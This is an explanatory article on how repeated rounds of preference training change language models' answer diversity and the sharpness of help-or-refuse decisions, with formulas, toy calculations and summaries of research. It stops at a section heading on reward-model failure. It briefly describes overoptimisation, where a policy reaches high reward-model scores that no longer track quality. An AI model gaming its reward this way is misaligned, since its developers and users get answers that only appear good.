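# How repeated rounds of preference training change the diversity and robustness of language models

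## What a round of preference training is, and how its effects are measured

A language model assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from them. Its developers first train it to predict a large amount of existing writing, then usually train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next comes preference training, in which people compare pairs of the model's answers and the model is trained towards the kinds of answers they prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

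Many developers repeat preference training several times, collecting new comparisons on the newest version of the model before each repeat. A round is one cycle of sampling answers, gathering preferences on them and training on those preferences. One worry is that the model might offer a narrower range of answers after each round. Another is that its choices, such as whether to help or refuse, might become so abrupt that a slight change in the prompt reverses them. There is less evidence on both than there appears to be, because much of the work people cite covers a single round or a sequence of different training stages, not repeated rounds.

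### One prompt through one round

The model in training, called the policy, is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to each prompt $x$. For example, a prompt might come from someone who arrives late at a film and asks what they missed. The developer samples two responses from the policy. The first is "Not much." The second explains that the gardener is dead and the sister has lied to the police. A labeller prefers the second.

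That label is a bare choice with no number attached. To get numbers, the developer fits a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

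where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that labellers pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the comparisons, with $y_w$ the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost.

Now the developer trains the policy to score well on the reward model, but with a leash. The objective is

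$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model, and beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. A smaller beta lets the policy move further. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

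This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the old one, reweighted. Compare any two responses and their odds change by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in reward. With beta at 1, a one-point advantage multiplies the odds by 2.7. With beta at 0.25 it multiplies them by about 55. Two responses with exactly equal scores keep whatever odds they had before, so nothing in the formula works against variety as such. It works against lower scores, and a learned reward model will almost never score two different texts exactly alike.

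Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does the reward-fitting and the policy training in one step. Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution around, so that the reward appears in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between them, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write $o$ for the odds that the policy gives the winning response against the losing one (the probability of $y_w$ divided by that of $y_l$), and $o_{\text{ref}}$ for the same odds under the reference policy. Then

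$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{o}{o_{\text{ref}}}\right)\right].$$

Minimising the loss raises the odds of the gardener answer over "Not much", relative to their value in the reference policy. The updates are strongest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Training uses no separate reward model and no sampling.

### What a second round can change

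With either method, the comparisons become outdated because labellers judged responses from the old policy, and the new policy writes differently. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains that as training proceeds, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data, and the policy can reach high scores that no longer track quality. This is called overoptimisation. The obvious fix is a new round, in which labellers compare responses sampled from the current policy, making the data on-policy.

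Rounds of preference training can differ in several ways. The prompts may be new or the same. The responses are normally new, but the developer may also keep the old comparisons. Labels may come from new people, from the same people following new instructions, or from another model. The developer may train a new reward model from scratch or build on earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues consider using only the latest reward model, averaging the scores of all of them, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights. The reference policy may stay at the original SFT model or be updated to the latest policy, in which case the penalty measures distance from a different point each round. The policy itself may start from the previous round's final weights or from the early model's weights, in which case only data carry over. Wolf and colleagues also describe starting each round at a point between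 the previous round's initial and final weights.

These settings interact. In that halfway scheme, the KL penalty measures divergence from the model at the start of the round, so choosing the starting weights also sets the reference policy. A study that reports "three rounds" without saying which settings changed omits most of what a reader needs to know.

Many before-and-after comparisons don't separate the effect of repeated rounds from the effect of more data and training. Suppose a developer runs three rounds of 10,000 preference comparisons each and finds that the last model is less varied than the first. The last model has also had three times the data and, if each round continued from the previous round's weights, three times the training. A single run on 30,000 comparisons, all on responses from the original model, might have reduced variety just as much. A fair test would include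 that single run, with the same beta and the same total number of training steps, and compare the two final models. Any remaining difference comes from the repetition, which includes fresh samples, fresh labels, and a new reference policy if the developer changed it.

Wolf and colleagues include a more limited control, an option to sample a subset from each round's comparisons so that the reward model always trains on the same amount of data. Combining this with a reset of the weights gives early and late rounds the same amount of data and number of training steps, so they differ mainly in where the data came from.

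### Measuring variety

Per-prompt diversity is how much a model's repeated answers to the same prompt differ, and across-prompt diversity is how much its answers to different prompts differ. A model can lose one and keep the other. For example, a model that gives one fixed, correct sentence for each capital city has no per-prompt diversity but plenty of across-prompt diversity. A model that opens every reply with the same compliment has lost some across-prompt diversity, even if the rest of each reply varies.

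Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, put this into formulas. Sample $K$ responses to each of $N$ prompts, call the set for prompt $i$ $O_i$, and let $D$ be any score of how varied a set of texts is. Then

$$\text{per-prompt} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-prompt} = D\big(\{O_1[1], \dots, O_N[1]\}\big),$$

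where $O_i[1]$ is the first response to prompt $i$. Everything then hangs on $D$.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) compares two sets of replies to a question about what someone missed in the first 20 minutes. All five replies in one set amount to "nothing", including "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". The other set ranges from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?" A person sees immediately that only the second set varies in meaning.

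The distinct n-gram measure gives both sets high diversity scores, with little difference between them. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the measure is the share of n-grams in a set that are different from one another. The "nothing" replies have 16 different words out of 20, and the varied replies have 22 out of 25. For pairs of words, the "nothing" replies have 14 different pairs out of 15, and the varied replies have 20 out of 20.

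Self-BLEU fails in the same way. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the average BLEU score, a measure of word overlap, between each text and the rest of the collection. A higher score means less diversity, the reverse of most other measures. The five "nothing" replies share only one pair of adjacent words, "it was", so their overlap is slight.

Embedding distance is a better measure. A separate model turns each response into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of embeddings. To use invented figures, if every pair of "nothing" replies had a similarity of 0.9 and every pair of varied replies had a similarity of 0.2, the scores would be 0.1 and 0.8.

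The Vendi score turns the same similarities into a count. Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022) starts from the table of similarities between all $n$ responses, divides it by $n$, takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result and computes

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

It runs from 1, when all the responses are identical, to $n$, when they have nothing in common, so it can be read as a rough count of different answers. With the invented similarities, the five "nothing" replies score about 1.5 and the five varied ones about 4.7.

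For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For example, if one model solves each of two maths problems half the time, and another always solves the easy problem but never the hard one, both succeed on half of single attempts. With sixteen attempts per problem, the first model almost certainly solves both problems, while the second still solves only the easy one. Pass@k therefore gives some indication of coverage, the range of acceptable answers that a model still gives with appreciable probability, but it doesn't distinguish sixteen different proofs from the same proof repeated sixteen times.

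Automatic diversity scores vary in how well they detect differences in meaning. Tevet and Berant asked crowdworkers to write sets of responses that varied in meaning and sets that varied only in wording, then checked which scores could separate them. On completions of three-word prompts, distinct n-grams had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the true category, the Sentence-BERT embedding distance 0.68, and human ratings 0.78. When they instead varied temperature, the setting that controls how random sampling is, distinct n-grams did best, at 0.91 against 0.79 for human ratings. This suggests that temperature mostly changes wording. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that variety of wording held steady or rose across training stages of the open model Olmo 3, while variety of meaning fell. A study using only n-gram measures could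 therefore have reported no loss of diversity.

### A steep boundary need not be brittle

Some prompts call for a choice between kinds of response, such as helping and refusing. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model switches from one kind to another. Steepness is how quickly the probability of a response changes as the input crosses that boundary. Brittleness is a separate property, the tendency of the response to change when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as rewording.

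A toy model separates them. Let a request have a real level of danger $h$, let $w$ stand for some irrelevant feature of its wording, and let the model refuse with probability

$$p = \sigma\big(s\,(h - h_0 + c\,w)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the steepness, $h_0$ is the position of the boundary, and $c$ is how much the wording matters. Brittleness comes from $c$. If $c$ is zero, rewording has no effect, however large $s$ is.

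A developer wants a high $s$ with the boundary in the right place. A model with a gentler slope might refuse a plainly dangerous request only 70% of the time, and it would then comply at least once in ten independent tries with probability 97%.

When $c$ is not zero, a steeper boundary can make a model more or less sensitive to rewording, depending on how close the request is to the boundary. Suppose a rewording lowers the sum in the brackets by 0.5. For a request one unit inside the refusal zone, the refusal rate drops from 88% to 73% in a shallow model ($s=2$), but only from almost 100% to 99% in a steep one ($s=10$). For a borderline request, 0.2 units inside the zone, it drops from 60% to 35% in the shallow model and from 88% to 5% in the steep one. Steepness and sensitivity to rewording therefore need separate measurements, and the effect of training on sensitivity depends on how many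 real prompts lie near the boundary.

### The single-round baseline

Most claims about lost diversity trace back to a study by Kirk and colleagues of one round of preference training. They made three versions of a summariser for Reddit posts from the base model LLaMA 7B. The first had only SFT. The second had SFT followed by RLHF, using the algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation), about 64,000 human comparisons and a KL weight of 0.05. The third used best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes sixteen summaries and the reward model picks one, without changing any weights. Similar behaviour from best-of-16 and RLHF would mean the reward model is responsible, while a difference would suggest that the reinforcement learning is. They tested all three versions on Reddit posts and on news articles, which none of the three had been trained on, and used GPT-4 to judge each summary against a reference.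 They also ran a parallel comparison on instruction-following models that another group had released.

RLHF beat SFT on familiar and unfamiliar inputs in both tasks. It is less clear whether RLHF generalised better, in the sense of losing less performance when the inputs changed. On summaries, the drop was about the same for every method. On instructions, RLHF lost clearly less only on the hardest test, a set of multi-step requests. In the paper's check of its judge on 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time, but human raters preferred each 30% of the time. The sample is tiny, but the disagreement bears directly on the result that people quote.

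Across sixteen samples for each of 500 posts, RLHF summaries had much lower per-prompt diversity than SFT summaries, measured by both wording and embedding distance. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment on five sizes of OPT, an older family of models. In the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, embedding distance fell from 0.45 after SFT to 0.06 after RLHF, and the n-gram score fell from 0.79 to 0.07.

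The effect was much weaker across prompts. It was small for LLaMA, and best-of-16 did not show it, which suggests the reward model was not the only cause. The largest OPT model showed no effect, with SFT and RLHF both scoring 0.87 on n-grams and 0.73 on embedding distance. These results give little support to the popular idea of a model that produces the same text whatever the prompt.

Two other results from the study are rarely cited with its main finding. The instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in diversity, possibly because the measures suit short texts and RLHF answers tend to be long. Kirk and colleagues also tried KL penalty weights from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that higher weights lowered both quality and per-prompt diversity. Under the exact solution, a heavier penalty should instead keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model, but real training runs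 do not necessarily reach that solution.

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reuses the diversity protocol on Llama-3.1-8B and largely confirms the narrowing. Embedding distance was 0.46 after SFT and 0.24 after DPO. Performance on new inputs depends on the training method. For models trained only on Reddit posts, the table gives the share of summaries that an AI judge preferred to the human reference. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is related to PPO and scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt.

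| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

All three preference methods beat SFT on news by more than 20 points, as the 2023 result would predict. But DPO had the largest drop, and Karouzos and colleagues call methods of its type, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons, "highly brittle under domain shift", meaning that quality falls on a new kind of text. This finding has no bearing on whether a reworded prompt flips a choice, because it does not involve a decision boundary.

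In the same experiments, summaries became clearly less varied across prompts when every preferred summary came from a larger "teacher" model. Embedding distance fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 for DPO and similar methods, and summaries of unrelated articles began to follow one template that opened with "The article discusses". Win rates on news, as scored by the judge, rose despite this loss of variety.

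The main qualification comes from Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), who object in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* to counting bad answers as variety. They gave released models 108 open-ended programming tasks, sampled 32 programs for each, ran them all, and counted how many both worked and behaved differently from the rest. By that count, preference-tuned models were more diverse than SFT models, although they were less diverse when only working programs were compared. In an invented example that matches the direction of both findings, an SFT model writes 10 working programs, of which 9 are distinct, and a preference-tuned model writes 24, of which 15 are distinct. The tuned model repeats itself more but still produces more distinct working programs. Preference-tuned models were also more diverse on stories once quality counted, although another language model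 had to judge both the quality and the overlap.

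## Why repeated rounds can compound: an idealised model with numbers

One round of preference training usually makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike. Later rounds may reduce diversity further or leave it unchanged, depending largely on whether the developer updates the reference policy. An idealised model shows why. It assumes that labellers never change their preferences, the reward model captures those preferences exactly, and every round reaches its exact optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the model's numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

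### From one round to several

After one exact round, the new policy is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on a different family of generative models, proves this in a few lines. Call the reweighted policy $q$ and its normalising constant $Z$. Substituting $q$ into the training objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q).$$

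The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that minimises the other term, a penalty for differing from $q$. That penalty is zero only when $\pi = q$. Maximising reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model therefore means matching the distribution $q$.

Now suppose the developer makes each new policy the reference for the next round. Round 1 multiplies the starting policy $\pi_0$ by $e^{r_1/\beta}$, round 2 multiplies the result by $e^{r_2/\beta}$, and after $T$ rounds

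$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y) + \dots + r_T(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Because the rewards add up across rounds, $T$ rounds at beta with the same reward give exactly the policy that one round at $\beta/T$ would give. For example, five rounds at a beta of 0.5 are equivalent to one round at 0.1. In this model, repetition has the same effect as weakening the penalty, although no single round uses a weaker one. A single-round control at the original beta would therefore understate how far one round can narrow a model. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, identify the procedure as mirror descent, an optimisation method that takes a series of penalised steps, each measured from where the previous one ended.

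With a fixed reference, the rewards from successive rounds do not add up. The optimum of round $T$ is $\pi_0$ reweighted by $e^{r_T/\beta}$, and earlier rounds affect it only if their comparisons went into the latest reward model. Because this optimum is unique, a round solved exactly reaches it from any starting weights. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice of reference as a choice between two goals. A fixed reference keeps the search within a limited distance of the original policy, while an updated reference limits only the size of each step, so the model can move far from the original over many rounds.

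Some methods penalise distance from both the original reference and the previous policy. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), the exact update takes a weighted average of the two policies' log-probabilities, then adds a term for the new preferences. If the original reference has weight $w$, a preference from $k$ rounds ago keeps only $(1-w)^k$ of its initial effect. With a constant preference gap, the total effect levels off at the result of one exact round against the fixed reference.

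### Two answers over five rounds

If a prompt has two possible answers, each starting at 50% probability, and the reward gap between them equals beta, then each round with an updated reference multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e$, about 2.7.

| Rounds completed | Favoured answer, fixed reference | Favoured answer, updated reference | Chance that two samples differ, updated reference |
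|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 73% | 95% | 9% |
| 4 | 73% | 98% | 4% |
| 5 | 73% | 99% | 1% |

The last column matters for data collection because comparing two copies of the same answer doesn't show which answer people prefer. If the developer samples 100 pairs for this prompt before each round, about 50 are informative in round 1, about 4 in round 5, and about 1 in a sixth round. The shortage of informative pairs slows any further narrowing, but it also leaves little data that could reveal a mistake.

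With beta at 1, the reward gap is also 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula implies that labellers choose the favoured answer 73% of the time. After one round, the policy also gives that answer 73% of the time. After five rounds, it does so 99% of the time because the same evidence has been counted five times, although labellers still choose that answer only 73% of the time.

The usual check on drift, the KL divergence from the previous round, can also mislead. By round 5, the divergence from the original policy has reached 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two answers that began equally likely. But the divergence from the previous round has fallen from 0.11 in round 1 to 0.005, and a developer might conclude from this that the model has settled.

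### The same arithmetic at a decision boundary

The compounding rule also applies when the two answers are refusing and helping. Let $h$ be the danger of a request, and suppose the reward for refusing exceeds the reward for helping by $g(h - h_0)$, a gap that grows steadily with danger and changes sign at $h_0$. If the starting policy is equally likely to refuse or help on every request, then after $T$ rounds with an updated reference it refuses with probability

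$$p_T(h) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T g}{\beta}\,(h - h_0)\right).$$

The steepness is $Tg/\beta$, so it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a similar result for a single step, where sharpness equals the gap in advantage (how much better than average a choice is) divided by the KL weight. According to the paper, this identity describes an idealised update and may not hold exactly for the clipped updates common in practice.

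A request counts as uncertain if the model refuses it between 10% and 90% of the time. Uncertain requests fall in a range of danger levels of width $4.4\beta/(Tg)$, which shrinks as $1/T$. For example, if requests are spread evenly over danger levels from 0 to 10, the boundary is at 5, and $g = \beta$, then the share of requests that are uncertain falls from 44% after one round to 9% after five.

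A starting policy may already have a boundary in the wrong place, in which case extra rounds move the boundary toward $h_0$ as well as sharpening it. If the starting slope equals the slope that each round adds, the boundary moves halfway to $h_0$ after one round and five-sixths of the way after five.

Extra rounds do not make the model more sensitive to irrelevant wording relative to danger. Suppose wording shifts the reward gap by the same amount as a small change in danger, and does so in every round. Extra rounds then multiply both effects equally, so their ratio stays the same. If the wording errors vary from round to round, they partly cancel, and the ratio of wording to danger falls. Requests very near the boundary can still flip more easily because the boundary is steeper. Experiments on trained models are needed to test whether real refusals sharpen in this way.

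### Changing preferences, small samples and unfinished training

New comparisons can reverse the effect of old ones, because the rewards in the sum can be negative. If labellers favour an answer for two rounds and then disfavour it equally for two, its probability rises from 50% to 73% and then 88%, before falling back through 73% to 50%. Such a recovery always remains possible with exact rounds. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference did.

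Consistency across rounds therefore matters more than the size of any one preference. Suppose a reward model overrates a stock phrase by a tenth of beta. After one round, the phrase's probability rises from 50% to 52%, a change few evaluations would detect. After 30 rounds with the same error, it reaches 95%. If the error instead has a random sign each round, the total after 30 rounds is typically only about half of beta, enough to move one of the answers to 63%. New labellers and reward models reduce compounding to the extent that they make different mistakes.

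Finite samples can make losses harder to reverse. In the two-answer example, the disfavoured answer has a probability of 0.7% after five rounds, so a developer who samples 100 responses has about an even chance of never seeing it. Shu and colleagues analyse training on a fixed set of sampled responses. If those responses hold a share $m$ of the exact solution's probability, the best policy limited to them scores $\beta \log(1/m)$ below the exact solution on the training objective. At $m = 0.5$ the shortfall is $0.69\beta$, and more passes over the same data cannot remove it. Sampling again from the improved policy can, which is one reason to run several rounds.

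Chance can reduce variety even when labellers have no preference. In a simple example, two answers to a prompt start out equally likely, and each round samples 16 responses and sets each answer's new probability to its share of the sample. The chance that two responses differ then falls by a sixteenth per round on average, from 50% to 36% after five rounds, whereas the exact formula predicts no drift here. A language model does not store separate probabilities for each prompt, so it need not drift this fast.

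Unfinished optimisation changes the idealised model's results more, and the change favours updating the reference. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which PPO and GRPO build. It gives an example with one prompt, where the starting model produces the best response at least one time in six. Training then drives the probability of that response almost to zero, even though the average reward keeps rising. The model does recover, but the number of steps this takes grows exponentially as the target accuracy tightens. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent the fall, because the penalty has to be weak for the model to become nearly optimal, and a weak penalty counteracts the fall only once the probability is already very low.

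In an invented example of how such a decline can begin, the best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, a nearly-as-good one has reward 0.9 and probability 3/4, and a useless one has reward 0 and probability 1/12. A gradient step changes each response's internal score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. That product is 0.026 for the best response and 0.044 for the nearly-as-good one, whose score rises faster only because it is more common. As a result, the probability of the best response falls slightly, whereas an exact round would have raised its odds against both other responses.

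Huang and colleagues prove that regularly resetting the reference to the latest policy mitigates the problem. A strong penalty can then keep each step short and easy to solve, while the sequence of steps still reaches the optimum. Resetting the reference therefore protects the best response as well as letting rewards add up. But their "coverage" measure is based on how readily the model produces an optimal response, so a model that always gives the same perfect answer scores as well as one with a hundred perfect answers. The result is encouraging for pass@k on problems with a single solution, but it provides little evidence about variety.

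### Retraining on the answers people pick

A related body of theory drops the KL penalty. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which the model produces $K$ candidates, a person picks one, and the developer trains the next model only on the picks. The person's choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to $K$ options.

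When the pool is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^r$. Ferbach and colleagues point out that $t$ rounds then match RLHF with beta equal to $1/t$, so the same compounding occurs without an explicit penalty. Small pools slow the compounding because one round can increase an output's probability by at most a factor of $K$, the pool size. With pools of two and a reward gap of 1, the favoured answer in the two-answer example reaches 62%, 72%, 82%, 89% and 93% over five rounds, compared with a rise from 73% to 99% when the pool is very large.

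They prove that the average of $e^r$ rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and that this variance shrinks to zero. The model converges to its starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. Outputs tied exactly for the highest reward keep their original relative proportions, and the probability of all other outputs falls to zero.

Mixing in data from a fixed reference at every round prevents this. If there are $\lambda$ curated examples for each reference example, and $\lambda$ is below $1/(K-1)$, the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds $-\log(1 - \lambda(K-1))$. With pairs ($K=2$) and one curated example for every two reference examples, the limit is 0.69, no matter how many rounds follow. Larger pools need a greater share of reference data for this guarantee to hold. With four candidates, the share must be more than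 three-quarters.

In their image experiments, Ferbach and colleagues trained a generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, then repeatedly generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator, as expected, produced almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. A second reward measured only the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, but the class proportions still became steadily more uneven because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in real images kept the proportions roughly even while the reward still rose.

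Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, examine how much small errors in the reward affect the outcome. Without reference data, an arbitrarily small error can lead to a final distribution that has no overlap with the error-free one. This can happen when two answers have nearly equal rewards, because the loop eventually gives all the probability to the higher-scoring answer, and a tiny error can change which one that is.

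Compounding can be slow when the reward gap is small. If the gap is a hundredth of beta, five rounds move an even split only to 51%, and reaching 99% takes about 460 rounds. The instability is in the training process, where a different reward produces a different model, whereas brittleness concerns how one finished model responds to different prompts.

Enough reference data makes the loop stable here too. For pairs of candidates, Zhao and colleagues' stability result requires a reference share above one half. With a share of three-quarters, reward errors of up to 0.1 can shift at most 2.5 percentage points of probability, however long the loop runs. They model disagreement between labellers as independent noise on each candidate. This noise averages out to leave a single shared reward, so without reference data the loop still narrows to whatever scores highest on that reward.

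### When labellers want different things

Disagreement can preserve variety if it has more structure. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) change one step in the loop so that a single reward function governs each choice from a pool, $r_1$ with probability $q$ and $r_2$ with probability $1-q$. For large pools, each round multiplies an output's probability by $q\,e^{r_1}/Z_1 + (1-q)\,e^{r_2}/Z_2$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the averages of $e^{r_1}$ and $e^{r_2}$ over the current model's outputs. Dividing by these averages preserves variety. When outputs that score well on $r_1$ become rare, $Z_1$ falls and the remaining ones get a bigger boost, because someone choosing by $r_1$ will pick one whenever it appears in the pool.

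The proof assumes that the two groups' near-best outputs form separate regions, that both regions start with some probability, and that outputs outside them lose probability every round. It also assumes limited leakage, which is the extent to which one group's reward supports the other group's region. If each group's share also exceeds the relevant leakage, neither region disappears. For two equal groups with a leakage of 0.14 each way, each region ends with between 42% and 58% of the probability. As leakage goes to zero, the regions' probabilities approach $q$ and $1-q$. In the simplest case, Falahati and colleagues show that this split is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains between parties, with each group's weight equal to its share.

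In the two-answer example, the outcome depends heavily on whether the groups are kept separate. If 60% of the choices come from people who favour answer A with a reward gap of 1, and 40% from people who favour B just as strongly, the update above settles at 72% A and 28% B. Ordinary RLHF instead pools all the comparisons into a single reward model. People choose A over B in 55% of the pooled comparisons, which implies a reward gap of only 0.19. Yet after 20 rounds with beta at 1 and the reference updated each round, A is at 98% and still rising.

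Large pools are also essential. With pairs, the selection rule for a single round gives

$$p' = p + p(1-p)(2\bar{P} - 1),$$

where $p$ is A's probability and $\bar{P}$ is the overall rate at which people choose A over B. At 55%, A gains in every round until B is gone. Alternating between groups gives B no protection, because a pair offers a minority only one chance to find its favourite. Preference training commonly uses pairs, so the theorem does not carry over to it directly.

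The experiments broadly support the theory for balanced groups. In a two-dimensional simulation, alternating rewards preserved two clusters, while a single reward left one. On CIFAR-10, Falahati and colleagues measured the entropy of the classes, which is 0 if every image belongs to one class and 2.30 if all ten are equally common. It was 0.03 with one preference, 1.10 with two equally weighted preferences and 1.69 with five. But with two preferences weighted 30 to 70, it was only 0.04, almost complete collapse, whereas a 30–70 split between two classes would have given 0.61. Preserving a sizeable minority preference was much harder in practice than the low-leakage limit suggests.

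Two of the experiments use text. In the first, a small GPT-2 model was retrained for 20 rounds towards two target lengths, and its outputs kept a wider spread of lengths when the targets were further apart. The second is the closest match to preference training and ran for 30 rounds on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model. In each round, the model generated 500 continuations and was fine-tuned on those selected by a helpfulness reward, a safety reward or an even mixture of the two. Distinct word pairs made up about 60% of all word pairs with the mixture, against 47% to 49% with either reward alone. Training on one reward alone also lowered the model's score on the other, so the mixture did better on the two rewards together.

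This is rare evidence from repeated rounds on a language model. However, the model only learns to imitate selected answers, without a KL penalty or any training on rejected ones. Distinct word pairs are also a poor guide to variety of meaning, because a model that alternates between a helpful register and a cautious one could score well without offering more ideas in either.

### A narrow target from the start

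All of these results concern movement towards a target over time. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that the target of a single round is often already narrow. A mode is a region of high probability, such as one way of solving a problem, and a varied policy has several. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate what a perfect optimiser would produce, whereas many people have blamed lost variety on poor exploration or on the direction of the KL divergence.

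A small beta is a problem because it greatly magnifies reward gaps. At 0.001, one of the paper's example settings, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 22,000. The model then almost always gives the higher-scoring answer, even when any reader would call the two equally good.

Equal rewards do not solve the problem, because answers with the same reward keep their relative odds from the reference model. Suppose a maths problem has two correct methods, both earning a reward of 1, and the starting model uses one nine times as often as the other. Training makes wrong answers less likely, but the ratio between the two correct methods stays at nine to one after any number of exact rounds, at any value of beta.

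Their remedy is to change the target. Two answers $a$ and $b$ have equal probability at the optimum when

$$r(a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a) = r(b) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(b),$$

so they add reward to good answers that are rare under the reference. In the maths example the bonus is $\beta \log 9$, or 2.2 beta. In repeated rounds, the developer would have to recalculate it from each new reference, since applying the original bonus twice would reverse the imbalance. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method increased diversity without reducing quality, on language models and on a model that designs molecules.

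*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the objective, specifically to maximising expected reward. In its account, the KL penalty counteracts this pressure but needs careful tuning. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They argue that the training method implicitly minimises the reverse KL divergence to its target, which leads the model to concentrate on some high-probability regions of the target and neglect others. On this account, the target may be varied, but the trained model fails to reproduce that variety.

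Comparing a trained policy with its calculated target would help separate the two explanations. In the two-answer example, the one-round target is 73%. If a trained model gives the favoured answer 73% of the time, the objective accounts for all the lost diversity. If it does so 95% of the time, most of the lost diversity comes from how the training fits the target, and the compounding formula would underestimate how much diversity several rounds can remove.

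## Early multi-round training at Anthropic and Meta

In the idealised model, the effect of repetition depends on what a developer carries from one round to the next. Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 and 2024 published the best-known early accounts of training large chat models in repeated rounds. Both restarted the policy's weights in each round and carried over data. Neither set out to study diversity, so most of the evidence about it in their papers is incidental.

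### Why reward models fail at high scores

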